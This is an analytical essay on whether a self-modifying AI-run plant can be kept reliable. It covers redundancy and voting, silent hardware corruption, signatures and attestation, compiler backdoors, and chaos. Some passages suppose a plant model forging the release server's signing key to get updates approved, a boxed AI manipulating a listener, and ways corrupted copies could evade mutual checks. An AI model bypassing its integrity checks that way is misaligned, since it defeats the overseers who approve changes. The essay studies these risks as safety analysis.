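If voters fail 1 per cent of the time and signals start out wrong 10 per cent of the time, one round of voting cuts the signal error rate to 3.7 per cent and a second cuts it to 1.4 per cent. With further rounds it settles just above 1 per cent. If the voters fail 20 per cent of the time, the error rate instead rises from 10 per cent to 22, 27 and 31 per cent over three rounds, and eventually to 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. Repeated voting preserves the signal in this design only if voters fail less than one time in six.

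A single wire can't be more reliable than the last voter on it. Von Neumann's solution, which he called multiplexing, was to carry each signal on a bundle of wires and count the bundle as a 1 if nearly all its wires are at 1. The machine does each logical operation in parallel, once for each wire in the bundle. A "restoring organ" then shuffles the wires and takes votes among them, so that errors don't multiply from step to step. Each wire is still wrong about 1 per cent of the time, but if the wires go wrong independently, the chance that a tenth or more of them are wrong at once is less than one in a million for a bundle of 100 and less than one in a trillion for a bundle of 200.

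So computation, like storage, can be as reliable as anyone wants if each part's error rate is below a threshold, even if no part is perfect. This matters for the dispute over self-modifying machinery because it means a checker made of fallible parts need not eventually fail just because those parts also need checking. But von Neumann also assumed that parts fail independently of one another.

### When copies fail together

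Suppose that in the exabyte example something occasionally flips the same bit in every copy at once. It might be a bug in the software that writes the copies. Let this be a billion times rarer than an ordinary flip, with a chance of 10⁻¹⁵ per bit per cycle. It still produces 8,000 wrong bits each cycle. With n copies, where k flips in the same place are enough to win the vote, and writing c for the chance of the common cause and W for the number of ways to choose k copies out of n, the chance that the plant gets a bit wrong is approximately

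c + W × pᵏ.

Adding copies shrinks only the second term. Going from five copies to seven reduces the total from about 8,080 wrong bits to 8,000, and going from seven to seven hundred makes no noticeable difference. Engineers call the remaining problem common-mode failure. Designers can reduce it by lowering c, for instance by keeping the copies in different buildings, on hardware from different manufacturers, and under software written by different people.

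Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system. Their experiment was about software. Some engineers had hoped that separately written programs would contain different mistakes, so that a vote among the programs would hide nearly all the mistakes.

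Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of the same program without discussing it with one another. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog.

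About half of the faults were in more than one program. In one case, the programmers had to check whether three points lay on a straight line from the angle at one of them. Several remembered that an angle of zero means a straight line but forgot that 180 degrees does too. The programmers had worked separately but on the same problem, and some parts of it were harder than others.

Supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed it. Forty years after the experiment, AI has made it cheap to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents from five suppliers, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 configurations, 48 produced a program that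 passed the 200 tests. When these programs were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometry error. The programs had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many of them calculated the circle that passes *through* all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is far too big. Using a different language or supplier often didn't prevent shared failures. Among pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, more than half of the pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

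Majority voting still helped a good deal. The average program failed on 387 inputs, while the average group of three failed on 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that had failed more than 10,000 times. The worst groups each failed on 419 inputs, probably because two of their three programs contained the circle mistake.

Still, a vote among all the programs in either experiment would have been right on every one of the million inputs, because no more than eight of the students' 27 programs ever failed on the same input, and 27 of the 48 AI programs never failed at all. Shared mistakes put a floor under the error rate only when a majority of the voters make them. If most of the agents had drawn the wrong circle, adding more agents would have made the wrong answer more certain.

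In practice, nobody knows beforehand which mistakes most of the voters share. Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. To show by testing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it without failure for about a billion hours, or 114,000 years. Testing many copies at once shortens the wait but can't show how the system will handle conditions that haven't occurred yet. These limits on testing support Ellen's weaker claim, that nobody can soundly guarantee safety over centuries, but give no reason to think that the floor is high.

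### Processors that silently miscompute

In 2021, engineers at Google and Facebook (now Meta) described processors that sometimes give wrong answers without raising an alarm, a problem called silent data corruption. Engineers had long assumed that a processor either works or visibly breaks. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) describes computational errors at Google that manufacturing tests had missed. The paper estimates that there are a few faulty cores (a processor's separate computing units) for every several thousand machines, as quoted in SRE Weekly's *Issue #273*. One core encrypted data wrongly but reversed its own mistake when decrypting it, so a check on that core would always pass, while any other core would decrypt the data to gibberish.

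*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) reports that tests on hundreds of thousands of machines at Facebook found hundreds of faulty processors. The team traced one case to a single core that, when rounding down to a whole number, correctly calculated 1.1⁵² as 142 but always gave 0 for 1.1⁵³ instead of 156. Software used this calculation to work out file sizes. When the result was zero, it treated the file as empty and didn't write it, so files went missing from a database.

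These faults were much more common than models based on radiation had predicted, and many were repeatable. Running the calculation three times on the same core would have produced three zeros, so a majority vote would also have returned zero. Error-correcting codes cut errors in a processor's memory about a thousandfold, but they don't cover every path that data takes through the processor. If a core writes a wrong answer to memory, the code will preserve that wrong answer. The remedy is to repeat the calculation on a different core, which takes at least twice as much computing.

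Training a large AI model makes the problem worse, because tens of thousands of chips work on one result. According to figures cited in *LLM-PRISM* (2026), silent corruption interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3 six times in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated one silent corruption event every week or two while training Gemini. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 37 interruptions from silent corruption or other numerical problems in a job on about 32,000 GPUs, 5.5 per cent of all interruptions. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than ten million.

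All 37 interruptions came from seven machines, so removing a few bad machines would prevent most of the trouble. But finding them took engineers between several hours and several days each time, and a plant without people would have to do this itself.

Automatic checks are improving but are still far from achieving the error rates in the exabyte example. *TrainSDC* (2026) deliberately corrupted calculations during the training of two small language models. Its detectors caught 71 per cent of the faults in one and 63 per cent in the other, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. They caught about four in five of the corruptions that affected 100,000 numbers, but only about two in five of those that affected ten. Small corruptions probably do less harm on average, but they can still stop a training run, as in the Meta example with 32 parameters.

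Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, describe how Meta now uses voting to find faulty GPUs. The system repeats a training step and compares checksums, which are short summaries of the results. If the checksums differ, all the GPUs in that machine do the same work, and the system compares every pair. A GPU whose result differs from all the others is the faulty one, and the system takes the whole machine out of service. The same check on new machines catches more than twice as much corruption as the manufacturer's tool. Zhang and colleagues still call silent corruption the hardest failure to control, and say it grows with cluster size.

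A vote among GPUs of one design would miss a flaw that they all share. Meta has a partial safeguard because it has trained tens of models on both AMD and NVIDIA chips, and the loss differed by less than 0.3 per cent between the two. A large design flaw in either company's chips would probably have caused a bigger difference, but a small one might not have.

### A threshold for AI

Anders Sandberg, who has been trying to put Landry's reasoning into mathematics, thinks AI may have a reliability threshold like von Neumann's. In *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he recalled that people had warned von Neumann against building a bigger computer than ENIAC, an early machine whose valves kept failing, because the bigger one would always be broken. Von Neumann's answer was redundancy. Sandberg expects that once AI systems are reliable enough,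 developers will be able to combine them in the same way and make failures extremely rare. He doesn't know where the threshold is, and doubts that anyone does, but thought AI might cross it within a few years.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), a system used redundancy to complete a long but simple task without errors. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The system asked a small language model for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other.

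Voting this way is very efficient when errors are rare and independent. A model that gets one move in a thousand wrong would make about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes cuts the expected number to about one, and a lead of three cuts it to about 0.001. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves more generally that the number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If the right answer is at least 50 percentage points more likely than any of ten wrong ones, 166 votes per step are enough to keep the total risk of error below 1 per cent over a million steps, and about 221 over a billion.

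The voters in the Hanoi experiment were all the same model. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) describes copies of one fixed model as a "maximally correlated ensemble", which suggests that voting among them should achieve little. Voting worked here because most of the model's mistakes were random, so asking again usually gave a different answer. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong both times. Over the full puzzle, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, both signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

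Voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. If the plant runs seven copies of a scheduler that has learned to favour the harmful solvent, all seven will vote for it. Hanoi is also a task where every move has a known right answer, and the model had instructions for finding it. *Odds Law* (2026) extends von Neumann's idea to problem-solving in general by replacing the reliability of the parts with how well a checker separates right answers from wrong ones. Sandberg's threshold is therefore a good reason to expect AI systems that rarely slip up, but a much weaker reason to expect them to notice harm they have never learned about.

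Ellen has also questioned how far Shannon's theorem applies. Someone interested in joining the work on substrate-needs convergence had argued that coding can make errors as rare as desired, and that there is no selection without variation. Ellen replied that Shannon had shown the first point for a single communication channel, and asked what happens when physical signals can leak into the environment and back by many routes.

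Having many channels is not a problem in itself. If a machine has a million channels and each fails with a probability below 10⁻²⁰, the probability that any of them fails is below 10⁻¹⁴, whether or not they fail independently. Von Neumann's result covers all of the many channels in his circuits because every signal travels in a form that the designer chose, with redundancy that shows when something has changed. Heat that spreads from one chip and disturbs its neighbour has no such redundancy. It can make several copies fail together, which raises the minimum error rate, although engineers can measure this effect and space the chips further apart. Error-correcting codes can't address leaks into the environment, such as the solvent, because these leaks needn't cause any errors in the data.

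## Cryptographic integrity checks

Error-correcting codes protect a file against accidental changes, but anyone who knows the code can alter the file so that it still passes the check. The seven-bit Hamming word 0110011 carries the data 1011. If someone flips only the third bit, the check detects the change. If they also flip the first two bits, the word becomes 1000011, every parity group has an even number of 1s, and the machine accepts the data as 0011. A longer code makes such a change less likely by chance, but hardly any harder to make on purpose.

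Cryptographic checks also resist changes designed to go unnoticed. A self-modifying system needs this because some of its own parts may be capable of searching for ways around a check. One of Ellen's critics thinks such checks could keep an AI's software intact until the end of the universe.

### From hash to attestation

Suppose the plant's training system produces a 40-gigabyte update to the scheduler, and a release server sends it to 1,000 controllers. Each controller first calculates the update's hash, a short fingerprint of the whole file. SHA-256, a common method, cuts the file into 625 million blocks and mixes them one after another into a running value of 256 bits. The final value is the hash. Changing one bit of the update changes about half the bits of the hash.

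Sandberg's "hashiness" is named after the way hash functions scramble their input. In Sandberg's model, hashiness makes a machine hard to control, but here the scrambling helps the controller. A file that differs from the real update by one bit is no closer to passing the check than a random file, so selection can't reach a match in small steps.

For an ideal 256-bit hash, finding a different file that matches the update's hash takes about 2²⁵⁶ trials, or roughly 10⁷⁷. A billion machines, each making a billion billion trials a second, would need more than 10⁴² years. Someone who writes both files has an easier task, because any two files with the same hash will do. They could show an inspector a harmless file and install a harmful one with the same hash. This takes about 2¹²⁸ trials, which the same machines would finish in about 11,000 years. A designer worried about this attack can use a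 longer hash.

A hash helps only if the controller has the correct one to compare against. If the server sends that hash with the update, anyone who alters the update can alter the hash too. A digital signature solves this problem, and small numbers are enough to show how RSA, a widely used scheme, works. The release server picks two secret primes, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. It also calculates a secret exponent, 7, so that 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 20.

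Suppose the update's hash is 5. The server raises 5 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. A controller raises 14 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the hash it calculated itself. The server keeps the 7 secret and publishes the 3 and the 33, which are all a controller needs to check the signature. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and use them to find the 7, but real keys use products of 2,048 bits or more, which nobody can factor with today's computers.

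Signatures don't expire by themselves, so someone could reinstall last year's scheduler even if it had a dangerous bug. Controllers therefore also store a version number and refuse to install anything older.

Something could still alter the scheduler after installation, so verified start-up checks it each time a controller powers on. A small program in read-only memory checks the signature on the next program, which checks the operating system, which checks the scheduler. Each checked program runs only if it passes. Nothing checks the program in read-only memory, so designers keep it short. These checks protect the files on the disk, but a bit that flips in working memory after start-up stays wrong until the next restart.

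Remote attestation lets another machine find out what a controller has loaded. A security chip in the controller keeps a register that returns to a fixed value at power-on. Whenever a program loads, the chip hashes the register's current value together with the program's hash and stores the result in the register. Software can add to the register this way but can't set it to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on every program loaded and on their order. The inspecting machine sends a new random number each time, and the chip signs it together with the register's value, using a key that stays inside the chip. A corrupted controller therefore can't reuse an answer it gave before it was corrupted. But the register records only what the controller loaded, so it doesn't change if an intruder takes over the scheduler through a bug while it is running.

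The scheduler that favours the harmful solvent would pass all of these checks, because a valid signature shows that a change was authorised, not that it is safe. In 2020, intruders got into the build process at SolarWinds, an American software company, and added a backdoor to its network-management program. SolarWinds signed the result as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Signatures make it much more important who approves a learned change and on what grounds, but they don't help anyone decide whether to approve it.

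### Copies that inspect one another

In a comment on one of Ellen's posts, the critic who was confident about integrity checks proposed that a superintelligent AI could protect its software with checksums and homomorphic encryption. It could also run a large population of copies that keep checking one another's entire software state and shut down any corrupted copy. The critic argued that selection would then need exponential time to make even one wrong bit persist. The critic offered this as evidence that at least one way around Ellen's argument exists, and expected a superintelligence to find better ones.

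A checksum is a short number that a machine calculates from a file, and simple checksums have the same weakness as the Hamming code. If the copies use cryptographic hashes instead, the commenter is right about stored software. Suppose machines checked 10²⁰ randomly corrupted files every second for ten billion years. The chance that any of them matched a given 256-bit hash would be less than one in 10³⁹.

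Homomorphic encryption, by contrast, lets a machine compute on data it can't read. In Apple's version, which Birch (2025) describes in the newsletter *In the future, everyone will be famous for 15Mb*, an iPhone encrypts a query, a server works out an encrypted answer without decrypting anything, and the phone decrypts the answer. The small RSA numbers show the principle. Cubing a number and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33 encrypts it, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. A server that multiplies 8 by 31 gets 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. Since 8 also encrypts to 17, the server has multiplied 2 by 4 without seeing either number.

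A faulty server could multiply by the wrong number, and the phone would decrypt a wrong answer with no sign of the error. So homomorphic encryption keeps data private but does not, by itself, keep it correct. It might help a little against a rogue component that needs to read another component's software to find a useful place to alter it.

Mutual inspection gives more protection but needs careful setup. A controller can't rely on a hash reported by its neighbour, because corrupted software could report the hash of the good version. It needs attestation or direct access to the neighbour's memory, and it needs to know what the neighbour's state should be. Two controllers with different jobs hold different sensor readings and plans, and after a week of separate learning, different models too. They can still compare the parts that should be the same everywhere, such as program code. Or they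 can all process identical inputs in step, as the Space Shuttle's redundant flight computers did, but then they learn no more together than a single controller would.

Ellen replied that success with flipped bits doesn't carry over to harder cases, from viruses to whole networks of factories. This seems too pessimistic about viruses. A virus that rewrites program code changes its hash, which the other copies would detect, though one that lives only in working memory or in learned weights, which are allowed to vary, might escape detection. Ellen is right about the factories, since every copy would hold the same solvent-favouring scheduler and comparing them would reveal no mismatch.

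The power to shut down other copies is also dangerous. A corrupted copy could shut down healthy ones, so the copies should act only when enough of them agree.

### Agreement when some copies are faulty

Reaching agreement is harder than counting votes, because a faulty copy may send different messages to different neighbours. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease named the problem in 1982 with a story about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan of attack although some are traitors. They proved that n copies can tolerate f faulty ones only if n is at least 3f + 1.

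Three copies, A, B and C, are too few to handle one fault. Suppose A sends the others an order about the scheduler update. The healthy copies must all do the same thing, and if A is healthy, they must do what A ordered. B receives "install" from A, but C reports having received "reject". If C is faulty and misreported the order, B must install. If A is faulty and sent two different orders, B receives the same messages, so it will install in that case too. But by the same reasoning, C will follow the "reject" order it received from A, so the two healthy copies will do opposite things.

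A fourth copy, D, fixes this. B, C and D each compare the order they received from A with the orders the other two report, then follow the majority. If a faulty A sends "install" to B and C but "reject" to D, all three have two reports of "install" and one of "reject", so they all install. If A is healthy and C is faulty, B and D still have two correct reports each.

Signatures relax the rule if messages always arrive within a known time. If A signs its orders, C can't forge one, and healthy copies can agree however many others are faulty. Without that time limit, the rule still applies. Up to f copies may be broken and silent, so a copy has to act once it has heard from n − f. But the silent copies might be healthy and merely slow, so up to f of the messages it received could come from faulty copies. For healthy messages to outnumber faulty ones, n − 2f must be greater than f, so n must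 be at least 3f + 1.

By this rule, a system of 1,000 controllers can tolerate 333 faulty ones, whatever they do. This guarantee is very strong if controllers fail independently, but one flaw in their shared software could make all 1,000 faulty at once. Byzantine agreement also ensures only that the healthy controllers act alike, so they could all install the same harmful update.

### The tools that build the update

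Programmers write source code that people can read, and a compiler translates it into the machine code that a controller runs. An inspector who reads the scheduler's source and finds nothing wrong is therefore relying on the compiler. Ken Thompson, a creator of Unix, showed in a 1984 lecture that this reliance can be badly misplaced.

In Thompson's attack, a compiler adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so Thompson added a second trick. When the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both tricks into the result. The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes both tricks from the source. From then on, compiling the clean source with the corrupt compiler produces another corrupt compiler, and reading the source code will not reveal the attack.

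This is unusually close to what Landry and Ellen fear. The trick passes from one generation of compiler to the next, leaves the reference that people inspect unchanged, and spreads because the system keeps rebuilding itself. If the plant's release server signed the output, hashes and signatures would preserve the trick on all 1,000 controllers. But a person designed the trick, and it has to recognise two particular programs and make a working change to each. Random damage is very unlikely to produce anything like that.

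David A. Wheeler worked out a defence that he called diverse double-compiling. It needs a second compiler from a different origin, which can be slow and clumsy:

1. Use the second compiler to compile the source of the suspect compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the output, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler.

The program from step 1 will usually differ from the suspect compiler, because the two compilers translate the same source differently. But if the suspect is honest, both programs do the same thing, so they should produce identical output when they compile the same source. In a 2009 dissertation, Wheeler tried this test on GCC, a widely used compiler, and the outputs matched. The test also exposed a Lisp compiler that contained a deliberate attack of Thompson's kind.

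The test fails if the second compiler contains the same trick, so the plant would have to maintain a second line of compilers that didn't descend from the first. It also shows only that the compiler matches its source, which could be harmful. And most of the scheduler update consists of trained weights, which come from a training run rather than a compiler. The plant could repeat the training on chips from another manufacturer, but different chips round numbers differently, so the weights would rarely match bit for bit. An inspector would then have to decide how much difference to accept, and a malicious change small enough to fall within that limit could go undetected.

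### Schemes that age

Mathematicians have not proved that forging a signature or matching a hash is hard. People trust these schemes because many experts have tried to break them and failed. A proof that any secure hash exists would settle whether P equals NP, which is roughly the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is easy to solve. Eisele (2026) notes in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that this question was still open in December 2026.

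RSA signatures are safe only while nobody can factor the published number. In 2020, a team set a record by factoring the 829-bit challenge number RSA-250. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that this took about 2,700 core-years on tens of thousands of machines. The record stood until September 2026, when Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260. According to *New RSA number factored*, breaking a key of that size is about as hard as guessing a 74-bit secret key.

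Sixteen days later, Weis (2026) published the factors of an 896-bit number in *RSA-896*. Claude had adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs. According to Eisele, the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which works out to roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the GPUs would otherwise have been idle.

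Keys of 1,024 bits, which some old equipment still uses, are getting weaker too. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, made it easier to forge signatures and factor keys of this size. Both Kovacs and Ivezic say that ordinary computers still can't factor 2,048-bit keys. A large quantum computer could, so standards bodies want everyone to move to schemes that a quantum computer shouldn't be able to break.

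Several of the replacements rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One is ML-DSA, a signature standard that some systems have begun to use to sign software, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026). ML-DSA uses *structured* lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes them more efficient. In November 2026, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices.

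The new attack is useless at the lattice sizes in use today. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than with older attacks. Cryptographers are worried because enlarging the lattices in a certain way would increase security much more slowly than anyone had believed. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, though it is unclear whether they will ever make it practical. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for using them.

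On 3 December, the US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to speed up the switch to them, and called on cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections because AI is advancing so quickly. Another lattice result would concern a designer more directly. Claude Mythos had already produced an attack on the signature scheme HAWK, which *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* discusses.

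The commenter's "exponential time" now looks less certain. Finding a file that matches a hash can be turned into a satisfiability problem, which means searching for true-or-false values that make a long formula true. Computer scientists had widely assumed for decades that the worst cases take exponential time, but an OpenAI model disproved this in October 2026. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search for any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Hashes are therefore as safe in practice as before.

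Blind variation alone wouldn't make this a problem, because random faults won't factor a 2,048-bit number. But the plant's own models may be at least as good at cryptanalysis as the ones that set this year's records. If one of them worked out the release server's secret key, perhaps while searching for a faster way to get updates approved, it could sign any update. A system meant to run for centuries will therefore sometimes have to replace its own checks.

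Engineers already plan for this. NIST (2025) uses "crypto agility" to mean the ability to replace cryptographic algorithms while systems keep running securely. Replacing them is still slow. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out the US plan for retiring schemes that quantum computers could break. The milestone for federal digital signatures is 2031, and NIST will disallow the old schemes only after 2035, as EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports.

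In the plant, controllers would normally accept a new public key because the old key had signed it. The plant must switch schemes while the old one is still secure, since anyone who can forge the old signature can install their own key. If the old key is stored in read-only memory, the plant must also replace the chip. CIRG recommends hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. A controller that required both an ML-DSA signature and a hash-based signature would stay safe if either scheme were broken, giving the plant time to replace it.

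Each time the plant replaces its scheme, it makes a learned change to the part that checks all the others. If it did this every 20 years, it would make 25 such changes in 500 years. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of an undetected mistake each time, the chance of at least one would be about 2.5 per cent, far higher than the chance that a corrupted file would ever match its hash.

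## Chaos, measurement limits and delay

Error-correcting codes and signatures protect what a system stores, but they can't limit what its parts do to the world outside. Landry and Ellen have a separate argument that no controller could keep up with those outside effects:

1. Sensors are noisy and finite, so a controller never knows the exact state of the world.
2. In chaotic systems, small differences grow exponentially.
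3. So the controller can't predict the effects of its parts for long.
4. So it can't correct those effects in time.

Sensors are imperfect, and Petillo adds in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* that actuators, the valves and motors through which a controller acts, are noisy too, and that every model simplifies. Some systems are also chaotic, though many aren't. The weak step in the argument is the inference that a system that can't be predicted can't be corrected, because a controller that keeps measuring and adjusting may not need to predict far ahead.

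### How far ahead anyone can predict

Suppose the plant vents some of its solvent as vapour and wants to know where the wind will take it. It measures the vapour's position with a small error δ. If the wind is chaotic, that error grows over a time t to roughly δe^(λt). The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which two nearly identical starting points move apart. A system that stays within bounds is chaotic if λ is above zero. The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, the largest error the plant can tolerate. Solving δe^(λT) = Δ for T gives the prediction horizon:

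T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

If λ is one per day, errors grow about 2.7-fold each day. For a plant that can tolerate an error of one kilometre, the horizon depends on the first measurement as follows:

| Initial error | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 metre | 6.9 days |
| 1 millimetre | 13.8 days |
| 1 micrometre | 20.7 days |
| 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres (the Planck length) | 87 days |

Measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about seven days. To forecast a year ahead, the plant would need an initial error of less than 10⁻¹⁵⁵ metres. The real atmosphere is even harder to predict, because small eddies change faster than large weather systems, which makes tiny errors grow especially fast.

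According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), chaos makes some predictions unreliable for a mind of any ability, and these seem to include some predictions about human brains. The page discusses a popular kind of story in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice with the next person they meet, setting off a chain of events no human could understand. If the chain depends on chaotic details, the AI couldn't have planned it either, so chaos limits dangerous schemes as well as safety measures.

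On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry also appealed to more basic limits, arguing that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle restricts what anyone can measure at very small scales, and that relativity does the same at very large ones, because light from some distant events has not reached us. Ellen's list of limits on sensors includes the Planck scale, at which physicists expect their current theories to fail.

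Quantum limits on measurement barely affect how well a factory can control its effects. By the uncertainty principle, if you know the position of a one-milligram grain of sand to within a nanometre, you can't know its speed to better than about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ metres per second. Over a year, that uncertainty changes the grain's predicted position by far less than the width of an atom. Chaos could eventually magnify even this error, so quantum uncertainty would limit forecasts if sensors became almost perfect. But errors from heat, wear and gaps between sensors are vastly larger and limit forecasts long before then. Quantum effects do matter inside chips, where electrons leak through barriers a few atoms thick, but engineers can measure the resulting faults like any others.

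Landry's argument doesn't depend on quantum mechanics. Rutt pointed out that even a deterministic universe would be unpredictable in practice, because tracking every tiny difference would take more computation than the universe could supply.

### Three bodies and a gas

Petillo offers two comparisons for judging how much this unpredictability matters. The first is Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which mathematicians forecast the course of civilisation much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas, where the chaotic movements of the molecules average out. The second is three bodies orbiting one another. Their motion is easy to simulate, but small inaccuracies in the model grow exponentially until the simulated paths no longer match the real ones. Petillo suggests asking which the world resembles more, since that determines how detailed an AI's model of it must be.

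Chaos alone doesn't settle whether a system can be predicted. The molecules in a litre of air are far more chaotic than three stars, yet the random variation in their pressure is less than one part in 100 billion. Some three-body systems are predictable too. Astronomers predict eclipses, which depend on the Sun, the Earth and the Moon, centuries ahead. The solar system as a whole is chaotic, but errors in predicting its motion take millions of years to grow threefold, so the chaos hardly matters over the 500 years in which Landry expects extinction.

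Whether unpredictability matters depends on what the controller needs to know. Nobody can predict which street a plant's solvent vapour will reach a month from now. But the plant can work out how much solvent it has lost this year without a forecast, by subtracting what it recovered and what is still in its tanks from what it bought.

Landry doubts that a self-modifying AI offers anything so convenient. In a second interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, Rutt argued that safety is an engineering problem. Nobody can guarantee that a bridge won't fall down, but engineers can reduce the risk until it is safe enough to build. Landry replied that engineers have equations for the forces in a bridge that roughly predict how it will behave, but nobody has even an approximation for AI systems, because they are chaotic at a basic level. Rutt then suggested sending a language model a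 million test inputs and studying the statistics of its answers.

Landry accepted this up to a point, but said it breaks down once outputs affect later inputs. For instance, people write articles about a chatbot's answers, and the next version trains on those articles. After enough rounds of feedback, testers no longer know which statistics to collect.

The claim that nobody has any approximation is too strong. Landry bases it on Rice's theorem, which concerns programs whose code is known exactly, whereas chaos concerns errors in what people know. Even a chaotic system is fairly predictable until its horizon. But the point about feedback is good. A test of today's scheduler on today's data shows little about how it will behave after three years of retraining on the results of its own decisions.

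The feedback argument also creates a difficulty for Landry, who expects these loops to converge over centuries on stable patterns that harm all life. If so, the details may be chaotic while the overall drift is regular, like the pressure of a gas. A controller could then measure the drift and counteract it. The effects can be both impossible to foresee and certain to be lethal only if the drift occurs in something the controller doesn't measure or can't change.

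### Correcting without forecasting

You can balance a broom on your palm without knowing where it will be in a minute, as long as you keep watching it and moving your hand. An airship in the same chaotic wind as the vapour could stay on course in a similar way. If λ is one per day and the crew can tolerate an error of a kilometre, a one-metre error leaves them 6.9 days to measure their position again and correct it. The prediction horizon is then the deadline for the next correction, and control can last as long as the crew keep meeting it.

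The controller may need surprisingly little information. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, cite an exact minimum that Nair and Evans worked out for linear processes, in which doubling a disturbance doubles all its later effects. Each independent pattern of disturbance, or mode, has a growth factor η, the amount by which it multiplies in one step if nobody intervenes. A controller can stabilise the process if and only if its sensors send it R bits per step, where

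R > Σ log₂|ηᵢ|,

and the sum covers the modes that don't shrink by themselves. Engineers call this the data-rate theorem.

Suppose any departure from the target water level in a tank doubles every minute, and the controller can locate the level only to within a band 8 centimetres wide. A minute later, the band is 16 centimetres wide. One bit from the sensor, indicating the upper or lower half, cuts the band back to 8 centimetres, and the controller then adds or drains enough water to centre it on the target. One bit a minute therefore stops the uncertainty from growing.

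If random splashing adds another centimetre of uncertainty each minute, one bit a minute is no longer enough, and the band widens by half a centimetre a minute. With two bits a minute, the band shrinks to half a centimetre. An occasional extra bit would also stop the widening, so the tank needs just over one bit a minute on average. By the same formula, a disturbance with a λ of one per day needs about 1.44 bits a day.

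*Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) extends the theorem to disturbances of any size and a link whose capacity varies. Gaps in such a link can be dangerous even if its average capacity is high. If the tank's sensor stops transmitting for ten minutes, a departure from the target grows about a thousandfold. The tank may have flooded by then, and extra data sent afterwards can't reverse that.

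Engineers have long used fast correction to fly aircraft that no pilot could control unaided. The X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, first flew in 1984. Without correction, a disturbance to its nose angle would have doubled about every 0.12 seconds. Its computers adjusted the control surfaces up to 40 times a second, so a disturbance could grow by only about 16 per cent between corrections. In theory, about eight bits of information a second could have stabilised this motion, though real aircraft use far more to cope with gusts and sensor noise.

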